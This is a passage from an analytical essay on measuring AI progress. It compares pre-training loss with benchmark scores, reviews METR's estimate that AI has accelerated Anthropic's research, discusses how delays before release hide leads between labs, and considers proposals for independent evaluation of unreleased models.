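| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
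| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3.

Kaplan's other objection is that if every lab had to stay above a certain loss, all of them would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't count. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than the pre-training it replaced. A shared limit could therefore push labs towards the same methods more than a shared benchmark does, since a lab can ignore a benchmark but would have promised to obey the limit.

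Loss can also show changes that public scores don't. OpenAI's loss curve departs from its earlier trend, while Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

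METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though the interval was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that results from public models alone would fit a different explanation, in which Anthropic made one jump with Mythos Preview and then returned to its usual pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made that explanation much less convincing.

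Mythos Preview may also have been an unusually large model, in which case some of the gain came from more computing power. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April report about the model, gives estimates from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on the date chosen for the start of the faster trend. At the time, Anthropic attributed the gains to human research.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more, because chips for experiments are also scarce. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally for finding better training methods:

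rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra thinks doubling the speed of overall progress requires discovery to be two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. The estimate rises to around 10 times if good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. These are informal guesses, and people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

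dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models in METR's chart scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points more than public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. These two were probably built on the same underlying models as the public ones, so the gap is weak evidence of how far ahead the next generation was.

Delays before release can be much longer. OpenAI announced o3's scores in December 2024, but METR didn't publish an estimate for the model until April 16, 2025, almost four months later. GPT-6 Astra was also in use before customers had it. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the model had already helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

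The delay between a lab's first internal use of a model and its public release matters more as research speeds up. If two labs release equally good models on the same day, but one has used its model internally for three months and the other for three weeks, the first lab has had over two months longer to use its model in building a successor. Their equal public results don't show this advantage.

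Acceleration can also make a lead look smaller than it is when the lead is measured in months. If two labs each gain 2 points a month, a lab that is 4 points ahead has a two-month lead. If both start gaining 4 points a month, the same gap becomes a one-month lead. Some of the recent shortening of lags between labs may have happened this way, without followers closing any of the gap in ability.

### Whether public tests help followers catch up

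A lab that is behind could train its models on tasks like those in AIRS-Bench and *Auto-Research Arena*, much as labs did with AIME-style mathematics. Labs can't do this with METR's private tasks, but they can still learn from its results that rivals' agents can now handle work of a certain length. If the gaps between labs narrow, they should do so mainly on well-specified research tasks.

As with coding, however, labs hardly need a benchmark to want this skill, because their own staff can use it. A lab that is behind is more likely to struggle to find out how the leader did it and to pay for the computing power.

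METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them because the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently considered its scores much less useful to rivals than information about how it works.

Money may widen the gap further. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to new models and large budgets for running them reinforce each other. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. A smaller lab could train an equally good model and match OpenAI on every public test, but still be unable to run the model on that scale.

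On balance, a tie on public benchmarks is weak evidence about which lab's research is moving fastest. Better evidence would require outsiders to test several labs' unreleased models on the same tasks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data. It also proposes that labs report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. These reports would be comparable only if the labs agreed on how to measure these things, and a lab that is ahead has an obvious reason to withhold some of the numbers.
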